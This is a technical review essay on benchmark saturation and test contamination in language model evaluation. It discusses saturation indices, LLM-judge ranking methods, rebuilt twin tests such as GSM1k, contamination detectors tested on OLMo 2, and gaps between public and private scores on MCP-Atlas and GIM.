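It makes sense for the formula to include test size, since the same gap on more items is better evidence. But Akhtar and colleagues describe test size as one of the strongest predictors of saturation, and test size is bound to help predict an index that is calculated from it. The survey therefore adds little to the statistical argument for larger tests, and it doesn't show that adding more easy items would help.

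### How much the result depends on the formula

Replacing the test size n with its square root is the most important choice in the index. When the exponent changes from 0.5 to 1, which restores the full test size, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the exponent.

Some reduction is reasonable because related items and differences in prompts and scorers add error that the simple formula leaves out. The index also compares the best and worst of five models, and some gap between them will appear by chance.

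For example, suppose five equally good models each take a separate set of 500 items and have a true accuracy of 80%. Luck alone typically puts the highest score about 4 points above the lowest. With the full test size, that gap gives an index of about 0.07, which wrongly suggests that the benchmark separates the models very well. The default gives about 0.89, which is much closer to the truth.

But taking the square root is only one way to reduce the item count. It treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, so halving the standard error takes sixteen times as many items instead of the usual four. Whether this is too harsh depends on the benchmark. A test with ten questions per passage needs a bigger correction than a test of the same size with unrelated questions, but the index applies the same correction to both. Comparing models item by item would be more precise, but public leaderboards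 rarely include the per-item results this requires.

Errors in the recorded data can also affect the index. An example row in the survey's appendix lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as having 564 items. Wang and colleagues, who used GPQA in their *MetaEval* experiments, report 198. The five scores in the survey range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which would give an index of about 0.80 with 564 items and 0.88 with 198. Both values are high, so this error would not change the benchmark's category, but a similar error could change the category of a benchmark near a cut-off.

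The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Because the true ceiling is usually unknown, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any model has achieved, and the best models are always close to that. LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly add new questions, has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table, at 0.99, although its top models scored only about 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation, yet LiveBench falls in the "very high saturation" group.

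This matters because stagnation can end. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, where scores stagnated until a breakthrough in how developers built models. Someone using the index to decide which tests to retire could discard a benchmark just before it became useful. The 48% is best read as the share of benchmarks whose top five scores were close together by one fairly generous standard.

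### Why hidden items may not delay saturation

The survey found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues had expected public ones to saturate faster, since developers can't train on items they have never seen. The slides for the talk list private test sets among the "myths" about what prevents saturation.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few private benchmarks. The text of one version of the survey lists 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones, while the copy that an author hosts lists 8 private and 52 public. Both versions report the same result. Benchmarks may be hard to classify as public or private because some, such as Humanity's Last Exam, have both kinds of items.

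Four private benchmarks provide little evidence about whether privacy prevents saturation. Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if every private benchmark had escaped saturation, a simple comparison of the two rates would have just missed the conventional 5% threshold for significance. With eight private benchmarks, the comparison could reach significance only if no more than one of them was saturated. The researchers also compared index values, which uses more of the information, but four or eight values are still very few, so the survey is compatible with privacy having no benefit or a large one.

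The private benchmarks may differ from the public ones in other ways, since makers who hide their items may also write harder questions or test fewer models. A fairer comparison would be to publish a random half of one pool of items, keep the other half private, and record how the top models' scores on each half change over several years.

Still, there are good reasons to expect hidden tests to saturate. Models improve in general, and a model that gets better at algebra will do better on algebra questions it has never seen. Developers can also learn what a hidden test is like from its public examples and train on similar material. Akhtar and colleagues favour this second explanation, arguing that secrecy stops helping once people know what kinds of items a test contains, but they did not measure how much developers knew about any of the hidden tests.

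Held-out items can still expose inflated scores. That test compares one model's scores on two sets of items, while saturation depends on the differences between several models' scores on the same set. Suppose five models score between 94% and 96% on 500 public items and between 86% and 88% on 500 held-out items of the same difficulty. The 8-point drop is good evidence that the public scores were inflated. But the five models are still within 2 points of each other, and the saturation index is slightly higher on the held-out items (0.96, compared with 0.91 on the public ones).

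Held-out items can restore some of a benchmark's ability to separate models when some models' scores are more inflated than others'. If only two of the five models had seen the public answers, those two would score lower on the held-out items while the other three scored about the same, and the scores would spread out. How much the held-out items help depends on how unequal the inflation was. If all five models had seen the answers, or none had, hiding the items would leave the ranking about as uncertain as before.

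Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence. They also recommend replacing hidden subsets from time to time, adding harder items, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test.

### Ranking models by the quality of their answers

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that developers and researchers often retire a saturated benchmark and build a harder one. Building a new benchmark takes time and money, so some researchers have tried to get more information from the old tests. Two models may both pass an item and still give answers of different quality.

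Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, used a language model to judge those differences. They chose four benchmarks: HumanEval for coding, GSM8K for school maths, MMLU for academic knowledge, and BFCL-v2 for calling software functions correctly. For each benchmark, they chose eight strong models with scores close together. The models' answers stayed fixed, so only the method of judging changed.

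For each task, SEAL runs a knockout tournament between the eight answers. A judge first sorts all eight together roughly by quality, so that the likely best answers don't meet in the first round. It then compares answers in pairs, voting according to a fixed set of principles and a more detailed checklist, and a program counts the votes to decide each match. After each round, a second language-model component, the meta-judge, identifies principles on which the remaining answers are still hard to separate and adds finer questions to the checklist. SEAL then combines the results from all tasks into one ranking.

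One HumanEval task, for example, is to write a function that checks, among other things, whether three numbers are integers. The first checklist had only a question about whether an answer handled details that the official tests didn't cover. Later versions had finer questions about whether the function checked all three inputs and whether it rejected 3.0, which has a whole value but isn't stored as an integer. The benchmark's own tests may miss these real differences between programs.

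A full comparison of every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements per task. SEAL used about 11.9 language model calls: one for the initial sorting, seven for the matches and most of the rest for refining the checklist. On HumanEval, this cut the estimated cost from $174 to $59. Chen and colleagues then measured how closely each method's ranking matched the one from the full comparison. In the table, 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

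| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BFCL-v2 | Judge calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark scores | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Judge marks each answer separately | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 8 |
| Tournament with an unchanging checklist | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 8 |
| SEAL | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 11.9 |

SEAL also picked the same winner as the full comparison on all four benchmarks, while the original scores never did. Its rankings were stable across four complete runs on HumanEval, with an average correlation of 0.97 between runs and the same winner each time. About half of the tasks produced nearly the same ranking as the full set on the three benchmarks where Chen and colleagues checked this.

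The gain over simpler judging is smaller than the headline result suggests. Having the judge mark each answer separately did as well as SEAL on HumanEval, at less than a third of the cost, and nearly as well on GSM8K. The correlations are also coarse with only eight models, since swapping two pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.95. The refined checklist helped most on GSM8K, where the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

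A more serious weakness is that the reference ranking also comes from a language-model judge. If the judge gives higher scores to long explanations or to answers that resemble its own, the same bias can affect both the tournament and the full comparison, so their agreement may reflect that bias rather than the models' quality. Chen and colleagues note that language-model judges are prone to such biases, but they didn't compare the rankings with human judgements or with the models' results on harder tests.

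The difficulty is greatest for tests like GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong. If two models both get the right number, the judge has to rank them on something else, such as how clearly they set out the working. GSM8K was not meant to measure that, though it may be worth knowing. The correlation of −0.57 between the judge's ranking and the original scores could mean that the judge was measuring a different quality, or just that the original order of eight closely matched models was mostly noise.

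In most cases, the transcript comparisons in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* predicted results on harder items. This is some evidence that answers to a saturated test still contain useful information. The evidence for SEAL is weaker, because it produces a stable ranking with few resources but has not yet been shown to produce a correct one.

### Giving more weight to discriminating items

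Another approach keeps the original marks but treats some items as more informative than others. In *MetaEval*, Wang and colleagues estimated how well individual multiple-choice items discriminate between models. Their statistical model combines item response theory with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise.

The statistical model gives every answer option a plausibility score, and language models are more likely to choose options with higher scores. It also assumes that each language model either has the knowledge needed to answer an item or lacks it, with a probability that depends on the language model's abilities and the skills the item requires. Having that knowledge adds a bonus, d, to the correct answer's score, and d is the item's discrimination.

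On an item with four equally plausible options, a model without the relevant knowledge has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. With that knowledge, its chance rises to 71% if d is 2 and 95% if d is 4. If d is 0, the knowledge makes no difference. If d is −1, the chance falls to 11%, so stronger models do worse than weaker ones. An incorrect answer key could cause this.

Wang and colleagues took the results of 213 models on five benchmarks, fitted the statistical model to 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. They sorted each benchmark's items into five groups by discrimination. The ranking of models on the most discriminating group had an average correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on the whole benchmark. On some benchmarks, the correlation for the least discriminating group was negative. GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning) all had a high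 proportion of items with negative discrimination.

The main use of these estimates is to shorten tests. The researchers grouped items with similar properties, took one from each group, and used a model's answers on this small set to predict its score on the full benchmark. The average error was 1.2 percentage points with 300 of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 items, and 2.3 points across the five benchmarks. On GPQA, a simpler method that chose items based only on which models got them right had a slightly lower error at the largest sample size.

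Those errors are small enough to rank models that differ widely in ability, but too large to rank the top models on a saturated benchmark. The top five models on MATH-500 are within one point of each other, so a shortened test with an error of 1 or 2 points can't put them in order. Even if the shortened test predicted the full scores perfectly, the models would still be nearly tied.

Weighting each item by its discrimination could do more, because it changes the score itself. On MuSR, it moved the top model down to sixth place and the fourth-placed model up to first. On MMLU-Pro and the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the top six stayed in the same order. Wang and colleagues don't compare the new rankings with any outside measure of ability, so it's unclear whether the original leader on MuSR or the new one is the better model.

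The weights are also poorly suited to detecting saturation, because Wang and colleagues estimate d from models of widely varying ability. An item that separates weak models from average ones can get a high weight even if all the best models pass it and it therefore adds the same amount to each of their scores.

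## Controlled experiments: rebuilt tests and models with known training data

Nearly all of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' survey are public, so for most of them researchers can't compare a model's scores on public and hidden items from the same pool. They can instead write new items using the original method and run the same models on both sets. A model can't have memorised items written after its training ended.

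A lower score on the twin can still have several causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divided the drop into three parts:

drop = inflation on the old items + extra difficulty of the new items + chance

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 old items and 82% on 1,000 new ones. If the new items are harder by 5 points, only 3 of the 8 points could come from an inflated old score, and chance could produce a drop of about that size. Adding items would reduce the effect of chance but would not help distinguish extra difficulty from contamination. Researchers therefore try to match the old and new items on everything that could make the new ones harder, including the source of the material, the people who write and check the items, the mix of topics and the length of the problems.

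### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests

Models tested on CIFAR-10 sort tiny pictures into ten classes, and those tested on ImageNet sort photographs into 1,000. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against both test sets for about a decade. CIFAR-10 was a good candidate for a rebuild because its makers had documented their method and drawn the pictures from a larger collection that still existed, as *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) explains.

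Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new pictures from that collection, and two graduate students labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photos uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Online workers checked the labels, and the researchers kept 10,000 photos.

Every model did worse on the new images. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

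new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. The better model's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69, so a 10-point lead would grow to about 17.

The newest models' scores fell the least. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, theirs should have fallen the most, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just harder, but acknowledged that their data couldn't rule out inflation that was the same for every model.

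They also showed how easily a rebuilt test can come out harder or easier. Each photo had an agreement rate, the share of workers who accepted its label. The researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photos, using different rules for choosing them:

| Rule for choosing photos | Average agreement rate | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the originals' agreement rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
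| Take photos with at least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the photos with the highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contained correctly labelled photos, but the choice of rule changed the average score by 14 points, about as wide as the range of scores across nearly all the neural networks tested.

The first version should have been a fair match, since the original photos had an average agreement rate of 71%. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the mismatch to noise in the agreement rates, which were based on only about ten workers per photo. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre photos, and some of them got high rates by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is tossed ten times, a few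 of the fair ones will come up heads each time and look like a match, but further tosses would show that they aren't.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photo. This time, the originals averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched photos 80.7%. After the researchers corrected for the mismatch, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. About two thirds of the apparent failure of the models came from how the test was built. Anyone who matches items on a noisy measure of difficulty can make the same mistake, and can correct it by measuring difficulty again with fresh data after choosing the items.

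### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024, top models scored above 95% on it, but it was unclear how much of that was due to leaked test problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a matching set of problems called GSM1k.

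For each new problem, a human writer looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote one with a requested number of steps, so that the new test would have a similar mix of short and long problems. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 remained after this check and a final quality audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make arithmetic harder for models, so the researchers discarded more problems until the two sets matched, leaving 1,205.

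Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, people solved 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data was older than GSM8K. Both did about equally well on the two sets.

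The last check is clever because those models can't have memorised either set. But they were weak at arithmetic, so they may have solved too few problems to reveal a small mismatch.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, where nearly every size and version did worse. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. GSM8K had become too easy for them, and their high scores did not depend on leaked answers.

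Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Memorisation seems to explain only part of the inflation. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test items, which should be higher if the model trained on them. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the model's drop was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the items a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K items, showed almost no drop. Developers can also inflate a score without leaking any items, for example by training on very similar problems or releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

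### Rebuilt tests for current models

The nearest equivalent for late-2026 models is MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October. They started with DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks in public code repositories. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to those repositories, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match.

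Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with two current models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. If the two versions were unrelated tests with one attempt per task, a drop would need to be about 13 points to be statistically significant, so DeepSeek's would be borderline and Kimi's fairly clear. The evidence is probably stronger than that, because the versions share underlying tasks and each model made several attempts.

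The cause of the drops is less clear. The altered tasks may simply be harder, since they add an unusual requirement that models can get wrong. Qin and colleagues don't report how often humans solve each version. Researchers also can't repeat Zhang and colleagues' check with old models, because those models would fail nearly all of these tasks.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, there is more direct evidence of memorisation. Terminal-Bench marks an agent's work with tests that the agent doesn't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some may be good guesses, since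 vocal ranges are textbook material. But in an earlier experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, the model kept following a hidden rule even after they had edited the task to contradict it. Extra difficulty can't explain that. (OpenAI has also reported leaks into training data for SWE-bench Verified, in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).)

### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

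The ImageNet rebuild showed that every score can fall while the ranking stays almost the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026) argue in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that this is the usual pattern for language models too. Leaks change the order only if they inflate some models' scores more than others'.

One study used results from 47 public models on four benchmarks, with a paraphrase for each of 3,691 items. The models' rankings on the original items and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

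A result like that is only informative if the method can detect contamination, so Xiao and Cheng also tested models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Models trained on test items did 18.7 points better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after adjusting for the difference in a clean model. Models trained only on the legitimate training items showed no such advantage. On GSM8K, two of the contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places when models were ranked on the paraphrases instead of the original wording, although two with milder training on the test moved by four places or fewer.

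On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording had made the items harder. Without an adjustment for this drop, every model would have looked contaminated.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.997 correlation. The method compares models with one another, so it can't measure score inflation that they all share, despite the paper's title. A correlation across 47 models of very different ability also provides little information about the few at the top. If the top four models had come out in reverse order and the other 43 had kept their places, the correlation would still have been 0.999. Finally, the models are old, from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

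Unequal contamination can make a ranking worthless. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. GPT-2 then scored 96.2% on MMLU, while the best model on the HELM leaderboard scored 80.9%.

Qin and colleagues found a possible case among models that companies had released. They tested four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then recited other items from the test with their answers, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval and 80% of those in GSM8K.

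The researchers then rescored all four models on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and from first place to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

That penalty is harsh, because a model that has memorised an item may also be able to solve it. Based on the published figures, ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K items it didn't recite and about 92% of those it did. It may also have memorised some of the items it didn't recite, so its true ability is hard to estimate. Still, ERNIE would lose first place if little more than a third of each model's credit for recited items was undeserved.

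An average over many models can hide a problem like this. Suppose ten models average 82% on an old test and 81% on its twin. The one-point drop could come entirely from one model that lost 10 points and went from first place to last. The results of a twin test should therefore include each model's change as well as the average.

When the ranking does change, the new test may be at fault. *SSP-Bench* (2026) suggests checking where the two rankings disagree. Disagreement confined to certain kinds of item is more likely to come from how those items were built, while disagreement spread evenly across the test is more likely to come from the models.

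### Contamination detectors on OLMo 2

Twin tests take a lot of work, so researchers have developed detectors that look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour on the existing items. To test a detector, they need a model whose training data they know. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, used OLMo 2, an open model family with published training data.

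Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may use to train models, and a test split for evaluation. OLMo 2 was trained on the training split of GSM8K, but not on its test split or on either split of MMLU or the reading test DROP. A good detector of training data should therefore flag only the GSM8K training split. Zarzecki and colleagues tried three detectors on models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

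LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar items that were definitely not in the model's training data. It computes several scores for how predictable each text is to the model, and uses half of the items to learn which scores best separate the two sets. It then tests on the other half whether the suspect items are more predictable than the comparison items by more than chance would explain.

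Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no unseen items are available. A separate language model learns to imitate the suspect texts and writes new endings for some of them. One classifier tries to tell real endings from imitations using only the text, and another also uses predictability scores from the model under investigation. If the scores improve accuracy, the model under investigation was probably trained on the real texts.

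CoDeC puts another item from the same benchmark before each test item as an example. The example usually helps a model that has never seen the benchmark, because it shows the format and style, but a model that has memorised the benchmark gains little and may even become less confident. CoDeC's score is the percentage of items on which the model's confidence falls. A model that scores above 80% counts as contaminated, below 60% as clean, and in between as unclear.

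| Split | In the training data? | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training | Yes | Flagged at all sizes | Flagged at 13B only | Flagged at 1B only |
| GSM8K test | No | Not flagged | Too few items to run | Flagged at 1B and 7B, unclear at 13B |
| MMLU training | No | Flagged at all sizes | Not flagged | Unclear at 7B |
| MMLU test | No | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
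| DROP training | No | Flagged at all sizes | Not flagged | Flagged at 1B |
| DROP test | No | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged at 1B, unclear at 7B |

LLM Dataset Inference detected every case of real contamination, but it also gave six false alarms, on the training splits of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the training and test splits differ in difficulty or style, and that the detector picked up this difference. If so, the error was the same as in the ImageNet rebuild, where a mismatch between two sets of images looked like a fault in the models. On better-matched data, splits of a large text collection called the Pile, the detector was right in 28 of 32 tests of a different model family.

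Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave no false alarms on OLMo 2 and was right in 13 of 15 runs, but a detector that never flagged anything would have been right in 12. A benchmark has too little text to train a model that imitates it convincingly, so the classifiers could tell real endings from imitations without any information from the suspect model.

CoDeC was right in only 9 of 18 runs. With the 7B model, it failed to flag the GSM8K split used in training and wrongly flagged the one that wasn't. Its score for the GSM8K training split fell from 86% for the smallest model to 17% for the largest, although all three models had trained on it.

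Across all 25 models with known training data, the detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, so a positive result from one of them is not enough to accuse a developer of training on a test. A positive result from the recitation test that detected contamination in ERNIE is far more convincing, since a model is unlikely to produce a whole page of test items by accident. But a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the test.

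### What these methods add, and what they cost

If a benchmark already has a held-out set that its makers split off at random, that set is usually better than a twin test, because random splitting matches the public and held-out items in difficulty. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a set, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Twins are most useful when a benchmark was entirely public from the start or its hidden items may have leaked. Researchers can use models with known contamination to find out how much contamination a method would miss, which they can't do with a twin or a held-out set.

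Building a twin mainly takes skilled labour. Zhang and colleagues discarded 43% of the school arithmetic problems they drafted. Difficult software tasks take much more work. The maintainers who wrote tasks for the coding benchmark FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each one, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. At that rate, a full twin of DeepSWE's 113 tasks would take more than 4,500 hours, or over two years of full-time work for one person.

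Generating items by program takes much less work. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposes Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program can produce endless new items of about the same difficulty, but few skills worth testing are that easy to turn into a formula.

Detectors need computing time, but they don't need people to write new test items. In Zarzecki and colleagues' runs, CoDeC took about three and a half minutes on average, LLM Dataset Inference 12 minutes and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 76 minutes. The detectors also need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on the same benchmark and pick out the unusual ones. An evaluator who can build only one twin test could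 use that comparison to decide which benchmark to rebuild.

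## Comparing scores on public and private items

An evaluator who suspects that a public score is inflated can compare it with the score on held-out items, and needs a twin test only if every item is public. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, held back part of its test data long before the current language models existed. Entrants see their score on one part of the test data during a competition, and their score on the other part decides the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants could submit repeatedly.

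That is reassuring about people who tune their models against a score. But it is less so for public language model benchmarks, because anyone can read the answers on most public splits, while Kaggle entrants normally don't get the test answers.

### Reading the two scores together

The table applies if the makers split one pool of items at random and the evaluator ran every model the same way on both parts.

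| Scores of the best models | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High and clustered on both public and private items | The items are too easy for these models | Write harder items |
| High on public items, clearly lower on private ones | Models have memorised public items, or developers have tuned against them; the private items still leave room to improve | Compare each model's gap with the others' and rank models on private items |
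| Clustered well below the top on both | Stagnation, faulty items or a faulty scorer | Inspect the items that every model fails |
| In a different order on private items | Some public scores are more inflated than others, or the differences are noise | Check whether the differences are significant before changing the ranking |

A random split gives the public and private parts about the same share of faulty items, so the private scores can't show that these items are limiting the best models' scores.

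A small gap doesn't prove that developers didn't train for the test, either. Training on thousands of problems in the same style raises both scores, so a model can show no gap and still be much better at the benchmark than at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Random splitting makes the public and private parts equally hard only on average, so in any one split the private part can be harder or easier by chance.

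If a model scores about 60% on both a set of 500 public items and a set of 500 private items, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 3.1 points. Chance alone will therefore produce gaps of up to about 6 points in either direction 95% of the time. Pairing can't reduce this margin, because no item appears in both sets.

An uneven split between public and private items makes the score gap noisier. With 1,000 items in total, the margin of error is about 6 points for a 500/500 split, 7 for 750/250 and 10 for 900/100. Benchmark makers who keep only a tenth of their items private, so that outsiders have plenty to work with, lose much of their ability to detect inflated public scores.

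With a 6-point margin, the check can miss a lot of leakage, and it is weakest on the benchmarks closest to saturation. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the items without memorisation and has also memorised some public answers. Each memorised item raises its expected mark from 0.6 to 1, so the model would have to memorise 15% of the public items to gain 6 points. For a model that can solve 95%, each memorised item adds only 0.05. The chance margin is also smaller at that level, but the model would still need to have memorised nearly half of the public items to exceed it.

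Comparing models helps show how much of a gap between public and private scores comes from harder private items, since those lower every model's score. If one model scores 7 points lower on the private half, only 1 point needs another explanation when the other models average a 6-point drop, but all 7 points do when the others average no drop.

The remaining noise depends on how similarly the models behave. Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences implies that about half the variance in each score comes from item difficulty that the models share. Comparing one model's gap with the average gap of many others removes that half, which cuts the margin from about 6 points to a little over 4. Comparing it with one other model's gap leaves the margin at about 6, because the second model's score adds its own noise.

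But subtracting the average also hides any inflation that all the models share. To tell whether a shared gap comes from inflation or from harder private items, an evaluator needs a model trained before the public items were published, like the old models that Zhang and colleagues used to check GSM1k's difficulty.

### The gaps on MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps for 20 models on a benchmark that comes close to this ideal. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools such as search engines and databases. One task asks for the abstract of a research paper and then for details of the advertising campaign with the highest engagement in a company's records. A language model checks the final answer against a list of facts it should contain, and the model being tested passes if it earns at least 75% of the available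 credit. The researchers randomly split the 1,000 tasks into 500 public and 500 private ones.

Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public tasks. The gaps ran from −0.8 to +9.6 points:

| Models | Number tested | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | +8.4 points |
| Google | 4 | +5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 6 | +4.8 points |
| Open models | 3 | +3.8 points |

(The remaining model was Meta's Muse Spark.)

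Bandi and colleagues call the gaps between public and private scores an "audit signal" and don't treat them as a ranking of who trained on the test. They note that they compared only a few models, that the groups differ in size, and that the gap doesn't vary consistently with a model's overall pass rate. They list exposure to the public tasks, sensitivity to the split, and differences in how each provider's models were run as possible causes.

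The numbers support their caution. The average gap across the groups, weighted by the number of models in each, is about +5.9 points, which an unlucky split of the tasks could produce. Testing more models doesn't make an unlucky split less likely, because they all take the same two sets of tasks. The largest gap, +9.6, is about 4 points above the average of the others, which is roughly the margin for chance under Wang's rule.

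The average for the open models is even less reliable because it covers three models, one of which, Kimi K2.5, is the only model that did better on the private tasks. If the +3.8 includes Kimi's −0.8, the other two averaged about +6.1, which is higher than Google's or Anthropic's average, so the group looks good only because of Kimi.

Kimi K2.5 is also the most unusual of the 19 models, with a gap about 7 points below the average of the others. Memorising public tasks can't make a model do worse on them, so either gaps of this size can arise without leaks, or nearly every model except Kimi benefited from one. OpenAI's o3 Pro, released in June 2025, had a gap of at least 7 points, as did all the other OpenAI models tested. If the public tasks appeared after its release, o3 Pro can't have trained on them, and most of its gap must have another cause.

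The OpenAI cluster is still worth a closer look because all six gaps lie between +7.0 and +9.6, and their average is 3.7 points above that of the other three groups combined. But models from one developer share training data and methods, so the six gaps are not independent evidence. The models also share a tool-calling interface, because the researchers used the one each provider recommends, and the public half may by chance contain more tasks that suit OpenAI's. A good next step would be to rewrite a sample of public tasks and see whether the OpenAI models' scores fall more than the others'.

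MCP-Atlas scored every answer with three different language models, and the choice of scorer moved a model's pass rate by 2.1 to 4.6 points. This choice affects the gap between public and private scores less than the scores themselves, because leniency on both halves mostly cancels out. The tasks also use live tools that can change from month to month, but the effect of those changes on the gap should cancel out too if evaluators run both halves at about the same time.

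### GIM's gaps before any items were public

Patel and colleagues tested the models on their GIM leaderboard while all 820 problems were still private, then released 615 and kept 205 private. None of the models could have trained on either set, so the gaps between each model's scores on the two sets are a baseline for ordinary noise when nothing has leaked.

Ability estimates from the 615 problems agreed well with those from the 205, with a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 set-ups. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.13 units on a leaderboard that spans roughly 3 units. For about one set-up in twenty, the difference was more than 0.45.

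Like other correlations across models of very different strength, the 0.97 figure is weak evidence about how top models with similar scores compare. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.62 with high reasoning effort and 1.55 with medium. This 0.07 difference is about half the median gap between the two sets of problems, so the public and private sets could easily rank such a pair differently even without a leak.

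The researchers plan to review any model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. This rule may flag far too many clean models. Most of the 95% intervals extend about 0.05 units either side of an estimate based on all 820 problems. By the same calculation, the standard error of the gap between the two parts would be about 0.06, so the limit would be about 0.12. More than half of the clean set-ups had gaps larger than that.

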